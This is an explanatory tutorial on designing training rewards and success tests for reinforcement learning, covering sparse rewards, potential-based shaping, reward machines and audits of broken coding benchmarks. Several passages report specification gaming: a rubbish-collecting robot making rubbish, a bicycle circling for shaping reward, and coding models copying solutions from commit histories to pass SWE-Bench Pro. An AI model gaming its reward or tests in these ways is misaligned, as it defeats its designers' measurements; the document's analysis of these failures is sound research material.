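# Specifying goals for learning systems when rewards are rare

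## Why a rare reward makes a goal hard to state

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. They do not program the solution to the task, so they can convey what they want only through the reward. Researchers call the work of choosing that number reward design.

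For many tasks, the obvious reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which is easy to write and understand. But an untrained system may almost never succeed, and a run of zeros gives it no information about what to do differently. Designers therefore add other things to the reward, such as credit for getting closer, and these additions can unintentionally change the task.

### A robot arm and a button

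*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presents 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one, the arm must press a button, and each attempt lasts 500 steps. At each step the robot receives 39 numbers about the scene, including the positions of its hand and the button and how far its gripper is open. It then outputs four numbers, three to move the hand and one to set the force in the gripper's fingers. The button's position varies, so memorising a single movement is not enough.

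The *policy* is the rule that turns the 39 numbers into the four. Training changes only the policy, not the arm, the button or the physics. One attempt produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions from the first step to the last. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory.

Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step that came before it:

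return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it comes after 100 steps and about 0.02 if it comes after 400. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return over the possible button positions and any randomness in the policy.

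Discounting changes the task a little. Suppose that pressing the button gives a reward of 1, once, and that two policies press it on every attempt, one after 100 steps and the other after 400. They succeed equally often, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the quick policy's return is about twenty times the slow one's. The designer may be happy with that, since speed is often welcome, but discounting added this preference for speed without the designer asking for it.

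### How slowly a rare reward teaches

A *sparse reward* is zero except on success or some other rare event. For the button, the reward is 1 on the step when the button goes in and 0 on every other step. Devidze (2024) explains in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* why learning from such a reward takes so long. Until the learner happens to receive a nonzero reward, it has nothing to update on, so it keeps taking the more or less random actions it began with. When a reward does arrive, it comes at the end of a long string of actions, and the learner cannot easily determine which of them earned it.

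Suppose that success requires ten correct moves in a row, and that an untrained policy picks each move at random from four options. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 4^10, or 1 in 1,048,576. After that many attempts, there is still a 37% chance that the learner has never succeeded. Adding one more move lowers the chance of success on each attempt to less than 1 in 4 million. Every failed attempt also earns the same reward, whether it had nine correct moves or none.

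Now suppose that the learner is told after every move whether the move was right, and can keep what it has found. It needs four tries on average to find each correct move, so about 40 tries for all ten, instead of a million. A reward that gives informative feedback at most steps is called a *dense reward*, and designers accept the problems that dense rewards bring because they reduce the number of tries so much.

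The toy example exaggerates the difficulty of reaching a button, because a real arm can reach one by many routes. It also leaves out that how rare a reward is depends on the policy as much as on the reward. A policy that gets each move right 90% of the time will complete all ten moves in about 35% of its attempts, so it receives the same 1-or-0 reward often enough to learn from it. A policy that gets each move right half the time will succeed in only 1 of 1,024 attempts. Sparsity therefore hurts most at the start of training, and a system that starts with some competence may be able to learn from a reward that a beginner could not.

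Yu and colleagues wanted existing algorithms to be able to learn every task, so they wrote a dense reward for each. The button task gives a reward from 0 to 10 at every step, with up to 2 points for bringing the hand near the button and up to 8 more for pushing it in. With these rewards, a standard learning algorithm (soft actor-critic) learned all 50 tasks to at least some degree. Yu and colleagues left training on sparse rewards to future work, so their results do not measure how much the dense rewards helped.

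### The number that judges and the number that trains

The *task metric* is the measure the designer uses to judge the finished system, such as the share of attempts that end with the button pressed. The *training reward* is the number the learning algorithm is designed to maximise. The two can be the same but often differ.

Yu and colleagues warn that the value of a reward does not directly show how successful a policy is, so they deliberately keep the two separate. For most tasks they define success as bringing the object within a small distance (5 centimetres, say) of its target. With the button reward, a failed attempt can score nearly fifty times as high as a successful one. A hand that stayed beside the button from the start and never pressed it could collect close to 2 on each of the 500 steps, for a discounted return near 200. A hand that wandered far away for 450 steps, collecting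 almost nothing, and then pressed the button and held it in for the last 50 would have a discounted return of about 4.

The best policy under this reward behaves as intended. It goes straight to the button and holds it in, for a return of nearly 1,000. But training passes through imperfect policies on the way there, and return is a poor guide to which of those press buttons.

A designer could skip the second number and train on the task metric itself. In *Eureka*, a study of rewards written by a language model, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) include this as a baseline called "Sparse". On their 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, the metric is either 1 or 0. For another nine tasks, they score each new reward on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the metric and 1 is the result of training on an expert's hand-written reward, wherever the expert's reward does better. They judge every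 result by the metric but still treat training on it as the baseline to beat, which makes sense given the million attempts described earlier.

### Choosing a reward as a formal problem

The paradox has a tidy mathematical form, which goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Their question was partly about animals. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but what an animal responds to from day to day is hunger, thirst and curiosity, so the signal that drives learning differs from the standard that selects the learner. They asked which signal serves the standard best. In the notation that later work on reward design uses, more or less:

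best reward = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ F( π(R) ) ]

R is a candidate training reward, and 𝓡 is the set of all rewards the designer is willing to consider. π(R) is the policy the learning algorithm produces when it trains on R. F is the task metric, which gives a policy a score; Singh and colleagues call it fitness. E is the average score, needed because training involves chance and the button is not always in the same place. Argmax selects the candidate with the highest average, which is the reward whose *trained policy* does best on the task metric.

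In the original definition, Singh and colleagues use F to score the learner's entire history, including early mistakes, and average the score over a range of environments, whereas Ma and colleagues score only the policy that training produces. Under the original definition, a reward that helps the learner improve quickly gets credit for every good step along the way, so it can score higher than a reward that leads to a slightly better policy much later.

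In the formula, R matters only through the policy it produces, so it need not resemble F. That policy, π(R), also depends on the learning algorithm, so the best reward for one learner may not be the best for another. An ideal learner, with unlimited time and the ability to find the best policy for any reward, could use the task metric as its reward if the metric can be written as a sum of step-by-step rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this is not always possible. When it is, the only reason to choose a different reward is that real learners have limited time.

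The designer also cannot calculate F(π(R)) from R alone. In Ma and colleagues' version of the definition, the designer can only query the metric, by training a policy and then measuring it. F need not be a formula; in *REvolve* (2024), a study of rewards for autonomous driving, it comes from people's judgements of the trained policies. Testing each candidate reward therefore takes a training run, and the resulting policies can differ greatly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at Edinburgh and Anthropic trained policies on eight rewards for the button task, all of them working code from a language model. They used the same algorithm and a million steps for each (about 2,000 attempts at 500 steps). The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

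Singh and colleagues ran a small experiment that illustrates the formula. A simulated creature lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the creature cannot eat while it is thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

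The simplest rewards copy the fitness rule, giving a positive value when the creature is not hungry and zero otherwise. Even the best of these did very poorly. The best of all 3,240 rewards subtracted 0.05 on a step when the creature was both hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. That 0.04 difference made water worth finding. Every reward that outperformed the best reward that ignored thirst had some such penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Rewards that penalized thirst too heavily kept the creature well watered but low on fitness.

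The plain reward failed partly because of the learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues suspect that the reward did so badly because it contains no negative values, and negative values would have pushed their particular algorithm to explore. The gap might well have been smaller with another algorithm.

### Faithful or learnable

The creature's thirst penalty shows a tension found throughout the subject. A reward given only for success matches what the designer wants but is hard to learn from, and adding terms to make learning easier may change which behaviour it favours. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the same two extremes, binary completion flags and rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned. Devidze similarly finds that a binary reward keeps the intended policy optimal but is uninformative, while hand-made rewards for subgoals inform the learner but can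 change which policy is best.

Booth and colleagues quote the field's standard advice that a reward should specify what to achieve and not how, but add that designers seldom follow it. Departing from this advice has drawbacks even when nothing goes visibly wrong. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, argue that shaping, the practice of adding terms to speed up learning, tends to build in the designer's ideas of how a person would do the task. If the arm gets extra reward for approaching the button from the front, an approach from the side becomes worth less, even though it would also press the button. At worst the system games the objective, scoring well without doing what the designer intended. Devidze recounts the textbook case of a robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and so makes more rubbish to collect.

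How much of this risk is worth taking depends mostly on how often the learner would succeed without help. If it would succeed once in three attempts, the reward alone may be enough, and additions are hard to justify. If it would succeed once in a million, the designer has to add something or start with a learner that already succeeds more often.

In practice, the designer writes a test of success, proposes a training reward, trains a policy on it and measures the policy against the test. The designer then looks at what the policy does, revises the reward and trains again. According to Shi and Knox, even experts still commonly design rewards by trial and error.

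## Writing the test of success

Before choosing a training reward, the designer has to write down what counts as success. This is easy for the robot arm, because a button is either pressed or not. In other tasks, a robot might carry a suitcase to the right room but break a vase on the way, or a language model might repair a program but give its new function a name nobody expected. The designer has to decide before training starts whether such results count as success.

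### Goals and rewards

A designer can give the system a *goal*, which describes the end state it should reach, or a reward, which assigns numbers to states and actions. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares how well ordinary people use each.

In their tasks, a short list of facts describes the situation at every moment, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". A goal lists the facts that must be true at the end, and the robot takes the shortest route to a state where they all hold. A reward is a table with a row for every fact and a column for every action. On each step, the robot earns the sum of the numbers in its action's column for the facts that are currently true. One of the actions ends the task, so a designer could put 50 in the cell for ending the task while the suitcase is by the door, and 0 everywhere else.

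Rani and colleagues argue that this recipe turns any goal into a reward, with discounting to encourage the robot to finish quickly. The recipe needs care when a goal requires several facts to be true, because the table adds up its entries. If the task ends with one of two facts true, the robot earns half the points. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns more by stopping there than by spending seven more steps on the second fact, since the delay would reduce the full reward to about 0.48 of its value (0.9⁷).

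A reward cannot always be converted into a goal. A robot with a goal takes the shortest route, so no goal can make it take a detour. Rani and colleagues prove that some reward makes any detour optimal if the detour never repeats a state. But the reward in their proof is zero everywhere, so everything else the robot might do is also optimal.

The all-zero reward is an extreme case of *underspecification*. Rani and colleagues start from one target trajectory and call an objective correct if the target is among its optimal solutions. A correct objective is underspecified if other trajectories are optimal too. It is *overspecified* if the target is the only optimal solution but a smaller objective would also single it out. A goal's size is the number of facts in it, and a reward's size is the number of nonzero cells.

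Suppose a robot must carry a suitcase to the door and the designer wants it to pass the window. If an equally short route runs past the stairs, the goal "the suitcase is on the floor by the door" is underspecified, because the robot may take either route. If the window route is the shortest, the same goal is enough. Adding "the robot's hand is empty" would overspecify it, because a suitcase on the floor already leaves the hand empty.

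The extra fact in this example is harmless. Underspecification is more worrying, because the robot may choose an optimal solution that the designer never thought of.

### What people wrote

For the main study, Rani and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Twenty-one had never taken an AI course. Fifteen of the participants watched videos of a robot or car, then wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. They did this for three tasks: carrying a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also has to recharge. Each task had about six or seven facts and four or five actions, so people chose a goal from a short list, while a reward table had roughly 24 to 35 cells to consider.

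The other fifteen people read a finished goal or reward and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. Two follow-ups then changed the writing task.

| Task | People | Answers per method | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
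| Writing, with scores for facts alone (suitcase task only) | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 45 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

In the main study, participants wrote correct rewards more than twice as often as correct goals, though the researchers had expected them to do better with goals. Three quarters of the wrong goals contained a fact that did not belong, usually one that was true only partway through the task. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" for a video that ends with the suitcase on the floor, and no end state can satisfy both. These participants had described a procedure, but a goal can describe only an end state. Points for holding the suitcase along the way fit more naturally into a reward table.

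When new videos showed which facts became false, the gap narrowed to 73.3% versus 66.7%, a difference of one answer out of 15. Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from confusion about what a goal is, but it is hard to be sure because the follow-up had only five people.

The scoring also helped rewards a little, because a reward counted as correct if it could produce the behaviour in the video, even when other behaviours scored equally well under it. Four of the 21 correct rewards in the main study were underspecified in this way. Excluding them lowers the share of correct rewards to 37.8%, still about twice the share of correct goals. Overspecification was far more common, which again surprised the researchers. Sixteen of the 21 correct rewards and six of the eight correct goals contained more than they needed.

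Writing rewards was harder than writing goals. On a scale from 0 to 20, writers rated the mental demand at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal. Neither measure differed clearly for people who only had to predict behaviour. Thirteen of the fifteen writers found goals easier, and eleven found them more intuitive. The writers also seem to have felt more successful with goals, rating their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards, although they got goals wrong more often.

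Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts handle rewards about as well as goals but strongly prefer goals, though they call the result preliminary. Their tasks involved no chance, and each was small enough for a person to consider every fact. Their statistical tests of workload also counted three answers from the same person as if they came from three people. The study does show that liking a method is poor evidence of using it well. Rewards also seem hard to get right, since more than half of those in the main study were wrong, and experts make mistakes with them too.

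### What one number per step cannot express

A reward can include points for things that happen along the way, but in standard reinforcement learning the reward for each step can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything earlier. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express this way. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less.

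No Markovian reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid whose state is just its position. The robot may go left, right, up or down, as long as it sticks to one direction. Skalse and Abate explain why in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024): any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. Suppose that "always left" and "always up" are both optimal wherever the robot starts. Then left and up are both best moves on every square, so a policy that goes left on some squares and up on others is also optimal, even though its path zigzags.

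The robot's state contains no record of its earlier moves. If the designer adds the previous move to the state, a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 for changing direction solves the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes the limit as applying to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks had no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. They also wrote an algorithm that finds a reward when one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. It treats the reward for each state as an unknown number and requires every acceptable policy to earn the same return, which must be higher than that of any unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. The algorithm then solves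 these linear equations and inequalities with standard methods.

The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, which designers of real robots seldom have. Knowing the environment matters because, as Abel and colleagues also prove, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### First coffee, then the office, and never a broken decoration

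Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the missing memory in a form that a designer can write by hand. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that keeps track of which stage of the task the system has reached. In their example, a robot moves around a simulated office. It must fetch coffee, then take it to a particular room (also called the office), and never step on a decoration. Two stages and an end state are enough:

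| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. When the robot enters the office square, it gets 1 if it has coffee; otherwise it gets 0 and the attempt continues. The policy receives both the stage and the robot's position. Including both in the state makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary learning algorithms work. The same method handles the task of moving in one direction, with a stage for each direction the robot might have started in.

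"Never" is weaker here than it sounds, because a robot that steps on a decoration only loses its chance of the final reward. If the robot's moves sometimes went wrong, the best policy might accept some risk of breaking something to save time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would accept up to an 18% risk for a shortcut that saves 20 steps.

The reward is as sparse as before, with a single 1 at the end, but the learner can use the machine itself as well as the rewards it outputs. After each move, the learner can work out what reward and next stage the move would have produced from every stage. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, the learner can still use that experience to learn the route the robot will need later. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a basic learning algorithm still finds an optimal policy with this addition, provided it keeps trying every action in every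 state.

A reward machine has a finite number of stages. It can require three cups of coffee by having a stage for each cup, but it cannot require as many cups as there were requests if the requests have no upper limit. Larger machines are awkward to write by hand, but Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues show in *LTL and Beyond* that software can produce them from many formulas in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One of their examples, for a game similar to Minecraft, is "Always avoid zombies."

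Reward machines and temporal logic can each express objectives that the other cannot. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective and found none that could express everything the others could and was also easy to optimise. A designer can use a goal if only the end state matters, but needs an objective with some form of memory if the order of events matters. The people who listed "holding the suitcase" as part of a goal were describing a stage of the task, and Rani and colleagues suggest comparing reward machines next.

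### When a test rejects correct work

For language models that write code, the test of success is usually a set of small programs that run the model's code and check the results. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used collection of 500 problems drawn from repairs that people made to open-source Python software. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, but does not see the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others already pass and should keep passing. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

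OpenAI assembled this collection in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one. The aim was to remove problems with unfair tests. Many remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This audit covered 138 problems, or 27.6% of the collection, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The faults divide as follows, as shares of the 138:

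- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, insisting on details of the code that a correct repair did not need.
- 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for features that the description did not mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, users wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

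OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole collection. It corresponds to 82 problems, and if the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, the share across the collection would be 16.4%.

These narrow tests do more damage than the overspecified objectives in Rani and colleagues' study. When there is a single target trajectory, adding an unnecessary fact to the objective changes nothing as long as the fact is true of the target. But a programming problem has many right answers, and an unnecessary requirement makes the test reject some of them.

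OpenAI at first recommended a newer collection, Scale's SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how human experts wrote out the requirements for each task and checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. OpenAI then audited this collection as well, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

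Not all of these tasks reject correct work. In 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass. The two reviews looked only at flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken ones among the other 445. A forum commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports checking the whole collection and finding 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

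Models can pass broken tasks, however. The pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this. Memory may explain some of the rest, as it did in OpenAI's first audit, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

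A test that requires a function name the task doesn't state does more harm in training than in a leaderboard. A correct repair with the wrong name scores 0, the same as no repair. If a model repairs the fault in one attempt out of ten, and one correct repair in twenty happens to use the hidden name, it earns a reward in about one attempt out of 200. Those rewards train the model to guess or remember names as well as to repair code.

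### Checks before training

It is cheaper to find these faults before training, when fixing one means editing a test and not repeating a training run.

A simple first check is to run the test on something that plainly does not do the task. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program that it can run but not read, and every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*. The equivalent of the dummy program for a robot arm is an arm that never moves. If success means that an object is within 5 centimetres of its target, and the object sometimes starts that close, the motionless arm will sometimes succeed.

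A dummy reveals only the weakest tests, so the designer also has to consider what else the system could use to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

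To find out whether a test rejects correct work, the designer can give the description alone to several competent people, let them solve the task in their own ways, and look into every failure. Running the test on the original solution is not enough, because tests are often written with that solution in mind. If hiring several people costs too much, the designer can do roughly what OpenAI did and have engineers compare the tests with the description line by line for tasks that a strong model keeps failing. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants anyone who publishes a coding leaderboard to also publish the results of such audits and any hidden requirements that the tests assume.

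The designer must also make sure that the test can detect what matters. The reward machine for the coffee task relies on a separate piece of code, the labelling function, to report events such as stepping on a decoration. In the simulated office, the robot's position is enough to detect these events. A real office might require a camera, and if the camera misses a broken vase, the robot still collects its full reward. Tests of the end state can miss damage too. An arm that has to place an object near a target can knock everything else off the table and still pass if the test measures only the object's distance from the target.

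A designer can find gaps in the test of success by listing everything that would make them reject the finished work and naming the measurement that would reveal each item. If an item has no measurement, the designer can add a sensor or another test, or have a person watch for it.

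## Adding partial scores without changing the goal

Partial scores can change which behaviour earns the most reward, so the designer should first ask whether the learner could succeed more often with the sparse reward unchanged.

### Leaving the reward alone

One option is to start from demonstrations. *Learning From Demonstration* (Schaal, 1997) observes that people rarely try to learn a task from scratch, and investigates how demonstrations can give a learner better starting values for its policy or for its estimates of future reward. In the earlier ten-move example, a learner that copies an expert well enough to get each move right 70% of the time already succeeds in about one attempt in 35. The learner can still depart from the expert's habits, because the reward still depends only on success. But somebody has to be able to do the task and record it in a form the learner can copy.

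If nobody can, the designer may be able to set easier tasks first. Each attempt could start with nine of the ten moves already made, so a random guess succeeds one time in four. Once the learner makes the last move reliably, attempts start with eight moves made, and so on back to the beginning. At each stage the learner has only one new move to find. This is easy in a simulator, which can start an attempt from any situation, but laborious with a real robot, because a person has to set up the scene each time.

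Hindsight experience replay makes use of failed attempts. It suits tasks in which the goal varies, such as pushing a block to a marked spot, where the policy receives the spot's position as an extra input. If the block ends up somewhere else, the attempt gets no reward. The method then stores a second copy of the attempt with the block's final position as the goal, so the copy counts as a success. The policy learns to push blocks to places it reached by accident, and because neighbouring spots need similar pushes, it gradually gets better at reaching the spot it was given. The method needs a rule that can score an old attempt against a new goal. It also needs failed attempts that achieve something, because relabelling an attempt in which the robot never touches the block teaches the policy nothing about pushing.

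None of these methods creates an incentive for behaviour the designer doesn't want. If they are unavailable or too slow, the designer has to add something to the reward.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected reward on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and received no punishment on the other half.

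A small example shows why this pays. A robot stands on a straight track, three steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot that walks straight there gets its reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the robot nearer:

walking to the goal = 1 + 0.9·1 + 0.81·(1 + 1) = 3.52

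stepping back and forth for ever = 1 + 0 + 0.81·1 + 0 + 0.81²·1 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The robot can get an even higher return, 5.74, by walking to one step short of the goal and rocking back and forth there. A learning algorithm that maximizes the return will therefore produce a robot that never reaches the goal.

A smaller bonus would help. In this example, walking to the goal is the best policy as long as the bonus is below about 0.27. But this limit depends on the discount factor, and it falls to about 0.02 when the factor is 0.99, because later rounds of the loop lose little of their value. Few real tasks are simple enough for a designer to work out the limit beforehand.

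Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20 by 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the learner's average performance got worse during training, because it had found a loop and increasingly followed it instead of heading for the goal. A success rate that falls while the training reward rises is a useful warning sign of this kind of mistake.

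The obvious fix, which is close to the general solution, is to penalize the robot for moving away from the goal. If each step away scores −1, stepping back and forth returns only 0.53, while walking to the goal still returns 3.52.

### Paying for where the robot is

The general solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number called its *potential*, written Φ (phi), which is higher for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the following on top of the task's own reward:

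added reward = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the partial score is 0.9 times the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. A robot receives credit when it moves to a better state and loses that credit if it returns.

To see what this does to the return, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

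The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. This is a telescoping sum. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term vanishes if the attempt ends in a state with zero potential. It also vanishes if the attempt goes on forever, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero (as long as the potentials stay within some limit). That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started, so its actions can't change it.

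On the track, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start, then −2, −1 and 0. The step from distance 3 to distance 2 now adds 0.9·(−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the step back adds 0.9·(−3) + 2 = −0.7. The next two steps towards the goal add 1.1 and 1.

walking to the goal = 1.2 + 0.9·1.1 + 0.81·(1 + 1) = 3.81

stepping back and forth for ever = (1.2 − 0.9·0.7)/(1 − 0.81) = 3.00

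The gap is 0.81, exactly the return that walking to the goal had before the designer added anything. Every policy that never arrives gets the same 3.00:

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With a bonus of 1 per step nearer | With potential = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Step back and forth at the start | 0 | 5.26 | 3.00 |
| Rock back and forth just short of the goal | 0 | 5.74 | 3.00 |
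| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The earlier repair, which adds 1 for a step nearer the goal and subtracts 1 for a step away, uses the same potential but leaves out the factor of 0.9. This in effect subtracts a tenth of the robot's remaining distance from its reward on every step. The penalty does no harm on a straight track, but where there are several routes, it could make the robot take a longer one because that route stays closer to the goal.

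### What the theorem covers

The telescoping sum proves the first half of Ng and colleagues' theorem, that deriving the added reward from a potential is *sufficient* to keep the goal unchanged. From any state, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so a policy is optimal with the added reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, and the designer does not need to know how the environment works. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return before shaping still falls 0.1 short afterwards.

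The standard form of the theorem assumes a finite number of states, and the added reward must use the same γ as the learner. Without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must be certain to reach an end state eventually, and that state must have a potential of zero. Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method", according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.

The other half of the theorem is that a potential is *necessary*. If the added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some task reward for which it can make a worse policy score highest. Roughly, an added reward without a potential gives two routes different totals, and their start and end points cannot account for the difference. Someone could then design a task in which the route with less added reward is better by less than that difference, and the learner would take the other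 route.

This half applies when the designer knows nothing about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner et al., 2022) shows that it still holds when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge. A bonus that doesn't come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular task. On the track, for example, walking to the goal remains the best policy with a bonus of 0.2 for each step nearer, even though no potential produces that bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task, which includes more than the potential-based ones. But the designer has to know a good deal about the task to use these additional changes safely.

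Both halves of the theorem concern the best policy. Training may stop well short of that policy, in which case the choice of potential matters a great deal.

### Shaping as a first guess

The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there. On the track this is 0.81 at distance 3, 0.9 at distance 2, 1 at distance 1 and 0 at the goal, where nothing more can be earned. With these potentials, every step towards the goal earns 0, including the last one, where the reward of 1 cancels the lost potential. Stepping back from distance 2 to distance 3 earns 0.9·0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the same mistake lowers the return in the original task by 0.171. The learner can therefore choose the best action from the immediate reward alone, without looking ahead.

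A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues estimated it for a robot on a grid, where each step subtracts 1 from the score and an attempted move works 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The robot makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative. They also tried half of this value, to test a potential with the right shape but the wrong scale.

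Many learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state and then behaving as well as possible. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proves that a learner with a potential-based reward makes the same updates as one that receives only the task reward but starts with the potential added to its Q-values.

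One step on the track illustrates the proof. The shaped learner starts with a table of zeros. The other learner gets no added reward, but its entries start at minus the distance to the goal. Both step from distance 3 to distance 2. Each update adds the reward just received to 0.9 times the best entry for the next state, then subtracts the old entry. For the shaped learner, the difference is 1.2 + 0.9·0 − 0 = 1.2. For the other, it is 0 + 0.9·(−2) − (−3) = 1.2. If each learner changes its entry by half this difference, the shaped learner's entry rises to 0.6 and the other's to −2.4, so they are still 3 apart. All the entries for that state differ by the same 3 between the two tables, so both learners rank the actions in the same order.

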